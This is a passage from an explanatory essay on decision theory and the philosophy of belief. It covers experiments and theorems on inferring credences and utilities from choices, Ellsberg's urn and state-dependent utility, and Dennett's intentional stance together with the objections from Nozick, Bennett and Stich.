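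In an earlier experiment at Harvard, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee had measured the utility of money by assuming that people's credences matched the stated odds. The Stanford group wanted to measure both utility and credences, and followed Ramsey's suggestion of starting with an event to which the subject gives a credence of one half. A coin toss didn't work, because most subjects in the pilot studies preferred betting on heads to betting on tails, or the other way round. Bets on odd or even numbers on an ordinary die had the same problem. According to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, several psychologists had already found that people distort even simple probabilities.

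The experimenters had a special die made, with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. They chose syllables that had practically no associations for people. A subject might be offered a choice between two bets. The first won 5 cents on ZOJ and lost 5 on ZEJ, while the second won 6 cents on ZEJ and lost 5 on ZOJ. Someone who thinks the two syllables equally likely will take the second bet for the extra cent. If a subject always picks the bet with the extra cent, whichever syllable it is on, his credence in ZOJ is one half to within the accuracy of the method. All 19 subjects passed this test.

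The subjects were male students who had signed up for dull work, such as stapling, at a dollar an hour. When they arrived, the experimenters invited them to gamble with their two dollars of wages instead. Runs of luck made the students optimistic or gloomy and changed their choices, so for most of the session they made all their choices before anyone rolled the die. The experimenters also switched between three dice marked with different syllables.

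To measure utilities, they set losing 4 cents at −1 and winning 6 cents at +1. They then looked for a loss such that an even chance of that loss or a 6-cent win was as good as losing 4 cents for certain. Its utility must be −3, because −3 and 1 average −1. Continuing in this way, they found amounts of money with utilities of −5, 3 and 5 as well. One student's figures were roughly these:

| Utility | Amount found for him, in cents | Amount if utility simply followed money, in cents |
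|---|---|---|
| −5 | −18 to −15 | −24 |
| −3 | −11 to −10 | −14 |
| −1 | −4 (fixed) | −4 |
| 1 | 6 (fixed) | 6 |
| 3 | 11 to 12 | 16 |
| 5 | 14 to 18 | 26 |

Almost any pattern of choices up to this point would have produced some figures, so the test was whether the figures predicted further choices. For example, the experimenters offered this student a choice between an even chance of losing 4 cents or winning $x$ cents and an even chance of winning 6 or 11 cents. Losing 4 cents had a utility of −1 for him, and winning 6 or 11 cents had utilities of about 1 and 3. He should therefore switch to the first bet when $x$ has a utility of about 5, which is somewhere from 14 to 18 cents. A person interested only in average winnings would wait until $x$ passed 21 cents. The student switched in the predicted range.

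Fifteen of the 19 students passed all the experimenters' checks of this kind, and 12 of the 15 had utilities that did not simply follow amounts of money. Of the four students who did not pass them all, two had been reluctant to gamble with their pay, and two were very tense and seemed to know that they were choosing erratically. When the experimenters retested eight of the 15, days or weeks later, seven gave substantially the same answers.

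They could then use the utilities to measure a credence other than one half. They made a die that could land on only four sides, so that each side had an objective chance of 1/4. Suppose a student is indifferent between a bet worth 3 if a chosen side comes up and $x$ if it doesn't, and a bet worth −3 if it comes up and 1 if it doesn't. Writing $s$ for his credence in that side,

$$3s + x(1-s) = -3s + (1-s), \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{1-x}{7-x}.$$

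His credence is 1/4 if $x$ is −1, and about 0.21 if $x$ is −0.6. The experimenters tried this on seven students, using three sets of outcomes for each. Five gave answers that agreed across all three sets, and four of those five had credences below 1/4. One student's credence was between 0.19 and 0.21.

This is good evidence that an experimenter can sometimes find both credences and utilities from choices alone. But Davidson and colleagues called their results on credence tentative, and did not test whether credences obey the full laws of probability. They assumed that a student's credences in an event and its opposite add up to 1, and suspected that additivity in general was less likely to hold. They had worked hard to remove luck, associations and complexity, all of which affect choices outside the laboratory. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak 1958)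 starts from the fact that people sometimes choose differently when they face the same options twice.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, described choices that conflict with Savage's theory even though people make them calmly and often stand by them on reflection. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and there are four bets:

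| | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. They know that bet 1 has a 30 in 90 chance of winning and bet 4 a 60 in 90 chance, but the chances for the other two could be anywhere in a wide range.

No single set of credences fits both preferences. Since the prizes are the same in every bet, someone who maximises expected utility will always choose the bet she thinks more likely to win. If she prefers bet 1 to bet 2, then

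$$P(\text{red}) > P(\text{black}).$$

If she prefers bet 4 to bet 3, then

$$P(\text{black}) + P(\text{yellow}) > P(\text{red}) + P(\text{yellow}),$$

and subtracting the credence in yellow from both sides gives $P(\text{black}) > P(\text{red})$. This contradicts the first preference. Different utilities for money would not help, as long as she prefers $100 to nothing. Her choices also violate Savage's second condition, because bets 1 and 2 have the same consequence if the ball is yellow, and so do bets 3 and 4. Changing that shared consequence from $0 to $100 ought to make no difference to her preference, but it reverses it.

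Savage could say that she has made a mistake, since he offered his conditions as norms for rational choice. But that doesn't tell an observer what she believes about the black balls. She may have no single credence in black, only a range from 0 to 2/3. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule on which an agent judges each act by the least favourable probability function in her set. Bet 1 then scores 1/3 and bet 2 scores 0, while bet 3 scores 1/3 and bet 4 scores 2/3, which produces the common choices. Or she may have a credence of 1/3 in each colour and dislike betting when she doesn't know the odds. Her choices among the four bets fit both accounts, so they can't show which is true.

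The second account could even make her choices fit Savage's theory. If losing after taking a bet with unknown odds is a worse consequence than an ordinary loss, then the table described the consequences too coarsely. Such redescription is sometimes reasonable, but Thoma, in her chapter *Decision Theory*, explains why it is dangerous. Suppose someone prefers *b* to *a*, *c* to *b*, and *a* to *c*. Her preferences run in a circle, which the theory forbids. But an interpreter can remove the circle by saying that "*a* rather than *b*" and "*a* rather than *c*" are different outcomes. If he may always do this, no choices could show that she is irrational. Thoma describes John Broome's remedy, which is to add that it would be irrational to care about some differences between outcomes. The interpreter then needs a view about what it is reasonable to want before he can work out what she believes.

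### Anchoring

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky collected many cases in which people's judgements depart from Bayesian decision theory. In one experiment, reported in 1974, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of each subject and then asked what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65, an effect they called anchoring.

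It conflicts with the Bayesian rule for learning from evidence. On that rule, the credence that someone should have in a hypothesis $H$ after learning evidence $E$ is

$$P(H \mid E) = P(H)\,\frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E)},$$

where $P(E \mid H)$ is how likely she thought the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Someone who thinks the wheel has nothing to do with Africa expects each number equally whatever the right percentage is. The fraction is then 1, and her credence should stay where it was.

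According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, defenders of Bayesian description have two replies. The first is that part of a person may follow the theory even if the person as a whole does not. Her visual system, for example, might estimate the shapes of things by Bayesian inference from the light that reaches her eyes, although she is bad at guessing percentages. The second is that people may approximate Bayesian inference. Falk Lieder and colleagues showed in 2018 that anchoring arises from one such approximation. Roughly, a person starts from the number she has just seen and adjusts it step by step towards a better estimate, but each step takes effort, so she stops before reaching it.

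The first reply may be right about vision, but it is not much help in finding out what a person believes. She cannot introspect the probabilities in her visual system, and she could well believe that a line is straight while that system represents it as bent. The second reply bears more directly on ascribing beliefs, but it makes the task harder. If she only approximates perfect reasoning, the observer needs to know how she does so before he can infer her credences from her behaviour, and he may have to find that out from the same behaviour.

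### What perfectly consistent choices leave open

Suppose a woman's choices meet all of Savage's conditions, and she is indifferent between getting a prize if it rains tomorrow and getting the same prize if it is dry. Savage's theorem gives her a credence of 1/2 in rain. But she might instead have a credence of 2/3 in rain and value the prize half as much if it rains. If the prize is worth 6 to her on a dry day and 3 on a wet one, the bet on rain is worth 2/3 × 3 = 2 and the bet on dry weather is worth 1/3 × 6 = 2, so she would still be indifferent.

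Economists call this state-dependent utility. Savage's third condition, which requires her to rank consequences in the same way in every state, rules out only some forms of it. It rules out someone who prefers ice cream to soup on a dry day and soup to ice cream on a wet one. But suppose that rain makes the woman listless, so that she cares half as much about everything. She still ranks all the prizes in the same order on wet days, so changing the prizes won't reveal the difference.

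The trick works in general. Let $p$ and $u$ be the probabilities and utilities from Savage's theorem, and let $q$ be any other probability function that gives every state some positive probability. Define a new utility for each state by

$$v_s(x) = \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(x).$$

Multiplying $v_s(x)$ by $q(s)$ cancels the $q$s and leaves $p(s)u(x)$. Every act therefore has the same expected value as before, and the new description fits every choice that the old one fitted. In the example, the probability of rain is 1/2 under $p$ and 2/3 under $q$, so utilities are multiplied by 3/4 on wet days and by 3/2 on dry days. The same outcome is then worth twice as much on a dry day as on a wet one.

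*Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) shows that two people may both satisfy Savage's conditions and make very different choices, yet an observer could still describe them as having the same credences and differing only in what they want. An observer cannot even tell from choices what someone considers impossible. If a man does not care what he would receive if a meteor struck, he may be certain that none will, or he may think that one could and that nothing would then be worth having.

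The woman's choices reveal more about her desires than about her beliefs. Rescaling preserves her ranking of prizes within each state and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, which is all most decision theorists want from a measurement of utility. But this does not tell them how likely she thinks rain is. The same ambiguity affects computer programs that infer beliefs from actions.

Ramsey had run into a version of this problem, which is why he insisted on ethically neutral propositions. The economist Robert Aumann raised it in a 1971 letter to Savage. He imagined a man who loves his wife, who needs a dangerous operation. The man would rather win $100 if she survives than if she dies, even if he thinks the two equally likely, because money would mean little to him without her. An observer who assumed that $100 was worth the same to him either way would wrongly conclude that he thought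 she was more likely to survive than to die.

The obvious remedy is to treat "$100 and his wife alive" and "$100 and his wife dead" as separate consequences, and Savage did intend a consequence to include everything that matters to the agent. But his theorem also uses constant acts, so there would have to be an act that gives the man $100 and a living wife even in the state in which she has died. It is hard to know how he would rank such an act, or how anyone could observe his ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu have shown that essentially the same theorem needs only two constant acts. Their result weakens the theory's assumptions but still allows rescaling.

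Baccelli also discusses a less familiar kind of ambiguity, in which an agent thinks that her own choice affects which state comes about. Suppose a manager believes that hard work would raise the chance of a large profit from 0.5 to 0.7. If she values the profit at 10 and the effort at −2, working hard is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 to her and coasting is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she is indifferent. A colleague who believes that hard work doesn't change the chance of a large profit, and who doesn't mind the effort, is also indifferent. The two behave alike in this choice even though they disagree about whether hard work makes a large profit more likely.

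### Zynda's rescaled beliefs

The philosopher Lyle Zynda found a different gap in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000). He left the utilities alone and changed both the beliefs and the rule for choosing. Let $P$ be the credences that the theorem assigns to someone, and define a new measure of belief by

$$b = 9P + 1.$$

It runs from 1 for what she is certain is false to 10 for what she is certain is true. Now suppose that she does not maximise expected utility. Instead she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by her degree of belief $b$ in the corresponding state, adds up the results and subtracts the plain sum of the utilities:

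$$\sum_s b(s)\,u(s) - \sum_s u(s) = \sum_s \big(b(s)-1\big)u(s) = 9\sum_s P(s)\,u(s).$$

The result is always nine times the expected utility, so the two rules rank every act in the same order. For the woman with a credence of 0.6 in rain, carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5, a soaking 0 and a dry walk with free hands 10. Her $b$ is 6.4 for rain and 4.6 for no rain. Taking the umbrella scores 6.4 × 5 + 4.6 × 5 − 10 = 45, and leaving it scores 6.4 × 0 + 4.6 × 10 − 10 = 36. The expected utilities are 5 and 4, so she takes the umbrella under either rule.

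Zynda's degrees of belief do not obey the laws of probability, even allowing for a scale that ends at 10. The woman believes to degree 6.4 that it will rain and to degree 4.6 that it won't, which add up to 11, but she believes to degree 10 that one or the other will happen. This is a difficulty for a popular argument, which goes back to Ramsey, that consistent preferences show that a rational person's degrees of belief are probabilities. The theorem shows that an observer can describe her degrees of belief as probabilities, but not that he has to.

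The two descriptions may differ only in their units. A room that is at both 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit has only one temperature, and $b$ looks like a Fahrenheit scale for credence. The observer can translate each description into the other without loss, so the two may describe the same state of mind. This seems right if all that matters about a degree of belief is its part in producing choices. But if the woman really carries out one calculation rather than the other, the two descriptions differ in a way that her choices don't reveal.

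The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that some other rule might match a person's psychology better than expected utility, but suggests that inference to the best explanation favours expected utility as the description that reveals her beliefs and desires. Expected utility is certainly the simpler of Zynda's two rules. Theorems about expected utility do not guarantee that $p$ measures how confident someone is, so *Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Probability* aims for a theorem that would, working from comparisons of confidence.

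The rain example is harder than Zynda's case to dismiss as a difference in notation, because credences of 1/2 and 2/3 on the same scale are different opinions about how likely rain is.

### Credences without preferences

Some philosophers object to any attempt to define credences by preferences, even if the ambiguities can be resolved. David Christensen argued in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (2001) that credences do much more than guide choices. They also respond to evidence, support other beliefs and affect how people feel. He saw no good reason to define credences by just one of these connections. He proposed instead that the link between preferences and credences is normative. An ideally rational agent who wants a prize will prefer getting it if A happens to getting it if B happens exactly when she is more confident of A than of B. On this view, preferences are evidence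 of credences in people who are rational in this respect. Someone's preferences can fail to match her credences, and this is a fault in her, whereas defining credences by preferences would make such a mismatch impossible.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek went further in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). They imagined a Zen monk who forms opinions about the scene in front of him, some firmer than others, but is indifferent between all the ways things could turn out. Savage's theorem gives no credences for him, because it requires that he prefer at least one option to another. An observer who insists on describing him as an expected utility maximiser must give every outcome the same utility, and then every probability function fits equally well. Yet the monk seems quite possible, and so do milder cases of apathy. Eriksson and Hájek concluded that "degree of belief" is a primitive concept,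 which philosophers should not try to define by betting or preference.

A functionalist can accept that the monk has opinions, because a state can have a typical role without playing it on every occasion. The philosopher David Lewis similarly argued that a madman might be in pain without its usual effects, if he is in the state that has those effects in people generally. Likewise, the monk may be in the state that combines with desires to produce choices in other people. If he came to want a dry robe, his opinion about the clouds would start to guide what he did. This reply is weaker if everyone is like the monk and always has been, since there would then be no typical choices to appeal to. The functionalist would have to rely on the rest of the role, such as the way the monk's opinions change when he sees more of the sky, and so would have to agree with Christensen that there is more to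 a credence than its connection with preferences.

That concession helps because, once the role of a credence includes its typical causes, an observer can use evidence other than choices. If the woman who is indifferent between the two bets has just read a forecast that she trusts, and the forecast gave a 2/3 chance of rain, the better explanation is that she expects rain and finds wet days dispiriting. Her surprise might also be evidence, since a dry day should surprise her more if her credence in rain is 2/3. If Elliott's functionalist reading of Ramsey is right, Ramsey's theorem describes the causal role of credences in producing preferences. Savage's theorem could do the same, as long as we don't take it to describe the whole role of credences.

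In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg denied that the theorems can define credences and utilities, partly because real people do not meet the theorems' conditions. A definition that applied only to people with perfectly coherent preferences would imply that nobody has any credences. They also denied that the theorems can show that people ought to have credences that obey the laws of probability and to maximise expected utility. If someone ought to have coherent preferences, she ought to choose as if she were maximising expected utility, but someone whose actual opinions and reasoning were quite different might choose in the same way.

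Ellsberg's urn makes the first complaint decisive against a strict definition. An interpreter can avoid it by looking for the coherent preferences closest to a person's actual ones, as Buchak proposed, or by treating the theory as an approximation. But the interpreter must then say what makes one set of preferences closer than another, and different answers may give the person different credences. To meet the second complaint, an argument for the laws of probability needs a premise connecting preferences with what the person really believes. Christensen's link is one candidate, and the functionalist offers another.

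### Behaviourists and mentalists in economics

Economists who take the behaviouristic reading of decision theory would say there is nothing to dispute here. If two sets of credences and utilities fit all the same choices, they think an economist can use either, and there is no further fact about which is right. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to rebuild the theory of consumer choice on what people buy, without assumptions about what goes on in their minds. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a modern version in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), arguing that economic theory is about choices, so evidence about the brain can neither support nor refute it.

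Franz Dietrich and Christian List defended the opposite view in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016). They compared beliefs and preferences to the unobservable things that other sciences postulate, such as electrons. Physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories need them. In the same way, economists may treat beliefs and preferences as real mental states if their best explanations of behaviour depend on them. Choices are then evidence for these states, and economists have no reason to exclude other kinds of evidence in advance.

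Davidson and his colleagues at Stanford had taken a position between the two. They described their experimental subjects as choosing "as if" they were maximising expected utility, and wanted methods that dealt only with actual decisions. But they treated preferences as dispositions, for which choices are the only observable evidence, and thought it natural to see decisions as the result of how strongly people believe and want things. They thought the question of what these psychological factors are, apart from their role in decisions, belonged to a wider psychology.

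The difference can matter in practice. Suppose a healthy man declines insurance that would pay him £1,000 if he fell ill. He may think illness very unlikely, or he may think it fairly likely but expect to have little use for money when he is ill. His refusal fits both explanations. Then a doctor he trusts tells him that the risk is higher than most people suppose. If he had underestimated the risk, he may well buy the policy. If he had already allowed for it, he will probably refuse again. A behaviourist can add this second decision to the data, but to predict it from the first, he has to assume something about what the man believed.

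## Dennett's intentional stance, from 1971

An economist needs to observe a great many choices to recover someone's credences, but in ordinary life people work out what others believe from far less. A chess player can often predict a stranger's next move by looking at the board and asking what a sensible player would do. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett built an account of belief on this everyday method. He recalled in *Philosophy Now* that he first tried it out in a seminar on Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief*, a book about the logic of belief, where all but one of his colleagues attacked it.

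### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagined someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. She could take what he called the physical stance, working from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature to trace the energy through its circuits until it typed a reply. This would work in principle, but there are too many variables for anyone to do it. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when someone sees that the computer isn't plugged in and predicts that it will do nothing.

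She could instead take the design stance. If she knows the program, she can follow its instructions to predict the move, without knowing anything about the transistors. In the same way, people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. These predictions assume that the device works as designed, so they fail if it is faulty.

Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complicated for even their designers to predict from the program. A human opponent can predict the computer's moves better by asking which move would be most rational, given the rules, the aim of winning and what the computer has registered about the position. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. "Intentional" is a philosophers' term for states that are about something, as beliefs and desires are, and has little to do with doing things on purpose.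 If the opponent has left her queen undefended and the computer's bishop can safely take it, she should expect to lose the queen. Her prediction will fail if the program is weak or the machine breaks down. It may also fail if she is a worse player than the computer and can't find the best move herself.

Dennett used the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. In 1971 he avoided the question of whether such a system really has beliefs. Someone playing chess against a computer could say that it has beliefs or that it has "belief-analogues", and her predictions would be the same. She could also treat it as a rational player during the game and as a piece of wiring when repairing it, without contradicting herself.

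### What to ascribe

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described how an observer using this method decides which beliefs and desires a system has. She treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. She then predicts that it will do what an agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do.

The main rule for beliefs is to ascribe all the truths relevant to the system's interests that its experience has made available. A mouse that can see a cat waiting at the left hole and cheese at the right one believes that they are there. People don't usually know the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers in a room, although they could easily find out, because it doesn't interest them. For desires, the observer starts with basic ones, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain,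 and adds whatever the system believes to be the best means to them. The observer can therefore predict that the mouse will go right without having studied mice in mazes.

The rule doesn't cover false beliefs. Dennett thought these always need a special explanation, made up mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man in a bar may falsely believe that there is a snake on the next stool because he correctly believes that he seems to see one there and that the stool is a yard away. Dennett guessed that the rule would cover more than nine tenths of a person's beliefs, though he doubted that anyone could find an agreed way to count them.

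The neighbour with the umbrella could not infer a belief without assuming a desire, or the reverse. Dennett's solution was to assume that people generally have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances. If a man is standing under a tree in the rain, for example, an observer can infer his beliefs and desires from the weather as well as from his behaviour, because he can feel the rain and people usually dislike getting soaked.

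Dennett said the intentional stance works because natural selection has designed people and animals to believe roughly what they ought to believe and to want what they ought to want. He thought this explanation true but uninformative, because it leaves out how the machinery in their heads produces these beliefs and wants.

### Rationality without numbers

Dennett regarded game theory and economics as uses of the intentional stance, since both predict what people will do by assuming that they are rational. Bayesian decision theory does this too, but it needs credences and utilities, which Dennett's recipe doesn't supply. An observer who knows only that a woman thinks it may well rain and would rather stay dry can't tell whether she will take her umbrella. In a footnote, Dennett acknowledged this gap and credited the philosopher John Vickers with going further by considering the relative strengths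 of beliefs and desires.

Predictions from the intentional stance are often coarse. A typical chess position has many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. Someone using the stance can identify those few without knowing which one a good player will choose. They can't predict exactly what a stock trader will buy and sell, but they may be able to predict confidently that he won't buy shares in utilities today.

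Dennett's observer can use evidence that Savage's cannot, such as the forecast a woman read before going out. If she has no reason to distrust it, she ought to believe it, so she probably does. This inference assumes that she responds to evidence as she should, an assumption Ramsey's method did not make.

### The lectern and the Martians

Dennett himself raised the objection that if believing is just being predictable in this way, a lectern might seem to have beliefs. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett answered that the stance gives us no power to predict the lectern that we didn't already have, since we knew it would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance is often the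 only practical way to predict what they will do.

This answer has the awkward consequence that the same device could be a believer for one person but not for another. A clever engineer may understand a simple device so well that she never needs to think about what it believes, while her less gifted colleague does. The American philosopher Robert Nozick put the difficulty to Dennett in terms of Martians, to whom human beings are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. These Martians can calculate everything people do, particle by particle, without treating anyone as an agent. If being a believer depends on who needs the stance, they could truly say that people have no beliefs.

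Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, and predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords. He could have placed the order with different movements, or someone else could have placed it, with much the same effect on the market. The Martians would not see what these physically different events have in common unless they thought of them as ways of ordering 500 shares.

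He also imagined a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. A woman answers the telephone and says, "Oh, hello dear." She asks whether the caller is coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human, overhearing this, predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating the path of every vehicle on the way, including one that nearly hits the car at an intersection. The human's success with so little information would look like magic to the Martian.

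So we can choose any stance, but how well it works is an objective matter. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, made a similar point with a nautical chart. A sailor off the coast of Maine may steer by the chart or by a road map of Kansas, but he will do better with the chart because it shows where the rocks are. In *True Believers*, Dennett used this distinction to call himself both a realist and an interpretationist. He held that someone really believes a proposition if the most predictive interpretation of her as a rational agent includes that belief.

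This defence works for the stockbroker, but excluding the lectern still seems to depend on what observers already know. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggested a condition that doesn't depend on this knowledge. He held that ascribing beliefs and desires is legitimate only when they unify episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. A desire for General Motors shares unifies a telephone call, a letter and a shout across a trading floor. The lectern's supposed desire unifies nothing, because physics already gives a single simple explanation of why it stays where it is. Bennett thought Dennett had explained the importance of this kind of unity better than anyone, but should have made it a requirement.

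### Patterns and compression

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett tried to say more exactly what the Martians miss. He began with six pictures. A program printed each one as ten rows of ninety dots, with ten black dots followed by ten white and so on, making five black bars. It also reversed some of the dots at random, from 1% in the clearest picture to 50% in the most obscure, where nobody can see any bars.

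Suppose someone wants to send one of these pictures to a friend, who must be able to reproduce it exactly. She can go through it dot by dot, which takes 900 bits, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. Or she can describe the bars and add a list of exceptions. If $n$ is the proportion of dots that break the pattern, the most economical way of listing the exceptions takes about

$$-900\,\big[\,n\log_2 n + (1-n)\log_2(1-n)\,\big]$$

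bits. For the proportions that Dennett used, this comes to:

| Dots that break the pattern | Bits needed to list the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

Describing the bars takes a few more bits. In the clearest picture, it shortens the sender's message by more than four fifths, but in the most obscure one it makes the message slightly longer. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a series as random if no description of it is appreciably shorter than the series itself. Dennett conversely held that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than an item-by-item list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description. Creatures with different senses might easily see patterns that humans can't.

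Dennett used the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life to get from dots to beliefs. The game takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three on neighbours is on at the next tick, and any other cell is off. These rules are the whole physics of this world, and anyone can use them to calculate its future perfectly. Some groups of cells, called gliders, keep their form as they travel across the grid. With enough gliders and similar objects, a designer could in principle build a working computer and program it to play chess. The science writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing a general-purpose computer would take up about 10 trillion cells.

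Someone watching this enormous pattern could calculate each cell in turn. But if she realised that it was playing chess, she could predict what it would do by looking for a good move. This would save her trillions of calculations, though she could be wrong if the program played badly or a stray glider damaged the machine. Dennett thought that people save effort on the same scale whenever they predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him.

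The comparison with the dots is inexact, because the friend can reconstruct the whole picture with the list of exceptions, while "He wants to avoid the brick" leaves out almost everything about how the man's muscles move, and nobody would ever list the exceptions. Dennett allowed for this by pointing out that people often care only about the bars and ignore the noise. But then the length of a description can't be the only test, since an observer also has to decide which details don't matter. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett's account commits him to the reality of beliefs, and proposes a stricter test based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short computer program could carry out the interpretation. This test would presumably exclude an interpretation that worked only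 because someone had matched meanings to physical states one by one.

### When two interpretations do equally well

Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, betting on which dots will come next in a series. Jones bets on a simple pattern of bars and allows for a lot of errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works harder for each prediction. Both get rich. Brown may say his pattern is more real, but Jones can reply that he would have lost money if his own were an illusion.

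Suppose they are both interpreting a woman called Ella, and agree about most of her beliefs and desires. Out of 100 predictions, say, they agree and are right about 80, and agree and are wrong about 8. They disagree about the other 12, and each is right about six of those, so each is right 86 times in total. If nothing shows in advance which of them will be right when they disagree, neither can improve his system by borrowing from the other's. Dennett held that in such a case there may be no further fact about which set of beliefs is really Ella's.

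Donald Davidson, who also thought that more than one interpretation of a person could be correct, had compared the alternatives to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. That comparison suits Zynda's rescaled degrees of belief, but Dennett thought interpretations could differ more than the two scales do. Jones and Brown may disagree about whether Ella will order the steak or the lobster, or even about whether she will take her own life. If Brown is right about her death, Jones can attribute his own error to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about the steak.

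That is hard to accept, because something in Ella must settle what she will do in the last seconds before she acts, and it will favour Brown. Dennett agreed, but said that anyone who examined those details would have left the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. He also denied that interpreters may say whatever they like. If an interpreter says Ella thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, and then needs another odd story to explain why she thought that, the interpreter has got her wrong.

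A 2001 proof by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield bears on whether such ties can last. It shows, roughly, that if several descriptions of a random process all predict it as well as possible, only one of them is the simplest. Shalizi mentions the proof in his review of Dennett's book *Brainchildren* for The Bactra Review, but declines to say what it implies for Dennett's view. It may not imply much, since Jones and Brown have each given up some accuracy for a system they can use. But it does suggest that the tie depends on both being willing to give up that accuracy.

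### The lemonade seller

An observer following the recipe starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational, so that she believes everything that follows from her beliefs and never contradicts herself. People fall short of this all the time, in ordinary life and in laboratory tests of decision theory. In 1971 Dennett held that someone who avows contradictory beliefs cannot be coherently described from the intentional stance. He rejected building a permissible amount of error into the concept of belief. That would be like adding an "Official Tolerance Rule" to chess, under which a game with up to three illegal moves was still legal. Bad players may make that many without noticing, but they are still trying to play ordinary chess.

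In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) objected that people understand each other's mistakes perfectly well. In his example, a boy selling lemonade gives him 2 cents too little change. Stich assumes straight away that the boy isn't yet very good at sums. According to Dennett, we look for missing information or an unexpected desire before we question someone's rationality, but Stich does not suppose that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is a cheat. It is coherent to say that someone wanted to give the right change, knew what the coins were worth and got the subtraction wrong.

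Stich added two cases about blame. Oscar, a safety engineer, had data that logically implied an explosion was coming, but nobody could have known this until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. He has an excellent excuse. Otto's job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. If he says he remembered the instruction and saw the light, but it never occurred to him to order the evacuation, nobody will accept this, and people will look for a hidden motive. An ideally rational agent would have drawn both conclusions. Stich explained the difference by saying that we measure other people against ourselves rather than against an ideal, and we can imagine missing what Oscar missed but not what Otto says he missed.

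Stich also attacked the appeal to evolution. Natural selection favours beliefs that help an animal to survive and breed, and these need not be true. An animal that falls ill after eating one berry may be better off treating every similar berry as poisonous, even if most of them are harmless. He also doubted that anyone knows in general what an agent ought to believe, for example whether a frog should believe that there is a fly to its right, only that there is food there, or only that flicking its tongue will bring something good.

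Dennett replied in "Making Sense of Ourselves", also in 1981, and filled in the details of the lemonade case. The drink costs 12 cents, the customer hands over a quarter, and the boy gives back a dime and a penny. When the customer points out the mistake, we expect the boy to be surprised and embarrassed and to hand over 2 cents. We expect surprise because we think he believed he gave the right change, and embarrassment because we think he doesn't want to cheat. So almost everything we understand about him still depends on treating him as reasonable. Dennett thought there might be no definite answer to what exactly the boy believed about the sum when he got it wrong. He also denied having used "rational" to mean perfectly logical.

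The reply explains how people can make sense of the boy despite his error, but not how they could predict the error. Dennett admitted that players do predict lapses, for example that an opponent will forget about the knight once the queen has moved. He regarded such predictions as rules of thumb, learned from experience and added to a basic assumption of rationality, and thought that a scientific version of them would belong to the design stance. Stich calls a position of this kind clearly better than insisting on the ideal. The remaining question between them is whether the ideal adds anything once an observer knows which mistakes people tend to make. It seems to in the case of the boy's blush, since nobody needs a theory of bad arithmetic to predict that.

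### Block's machine and Peacocke's body

In his account, Dennett says very little about what has to go on inside a believer. Stich describes an example from Dennett's earlier work, in which two robots both act as a woman called Mary would. Ruth's internal processes closely resemble Mary's, whereas Sally gets the same results by quite different computations. Dennett held that Mary's beliefs are as useful for predicting what Sally will do as what Ruth will do.

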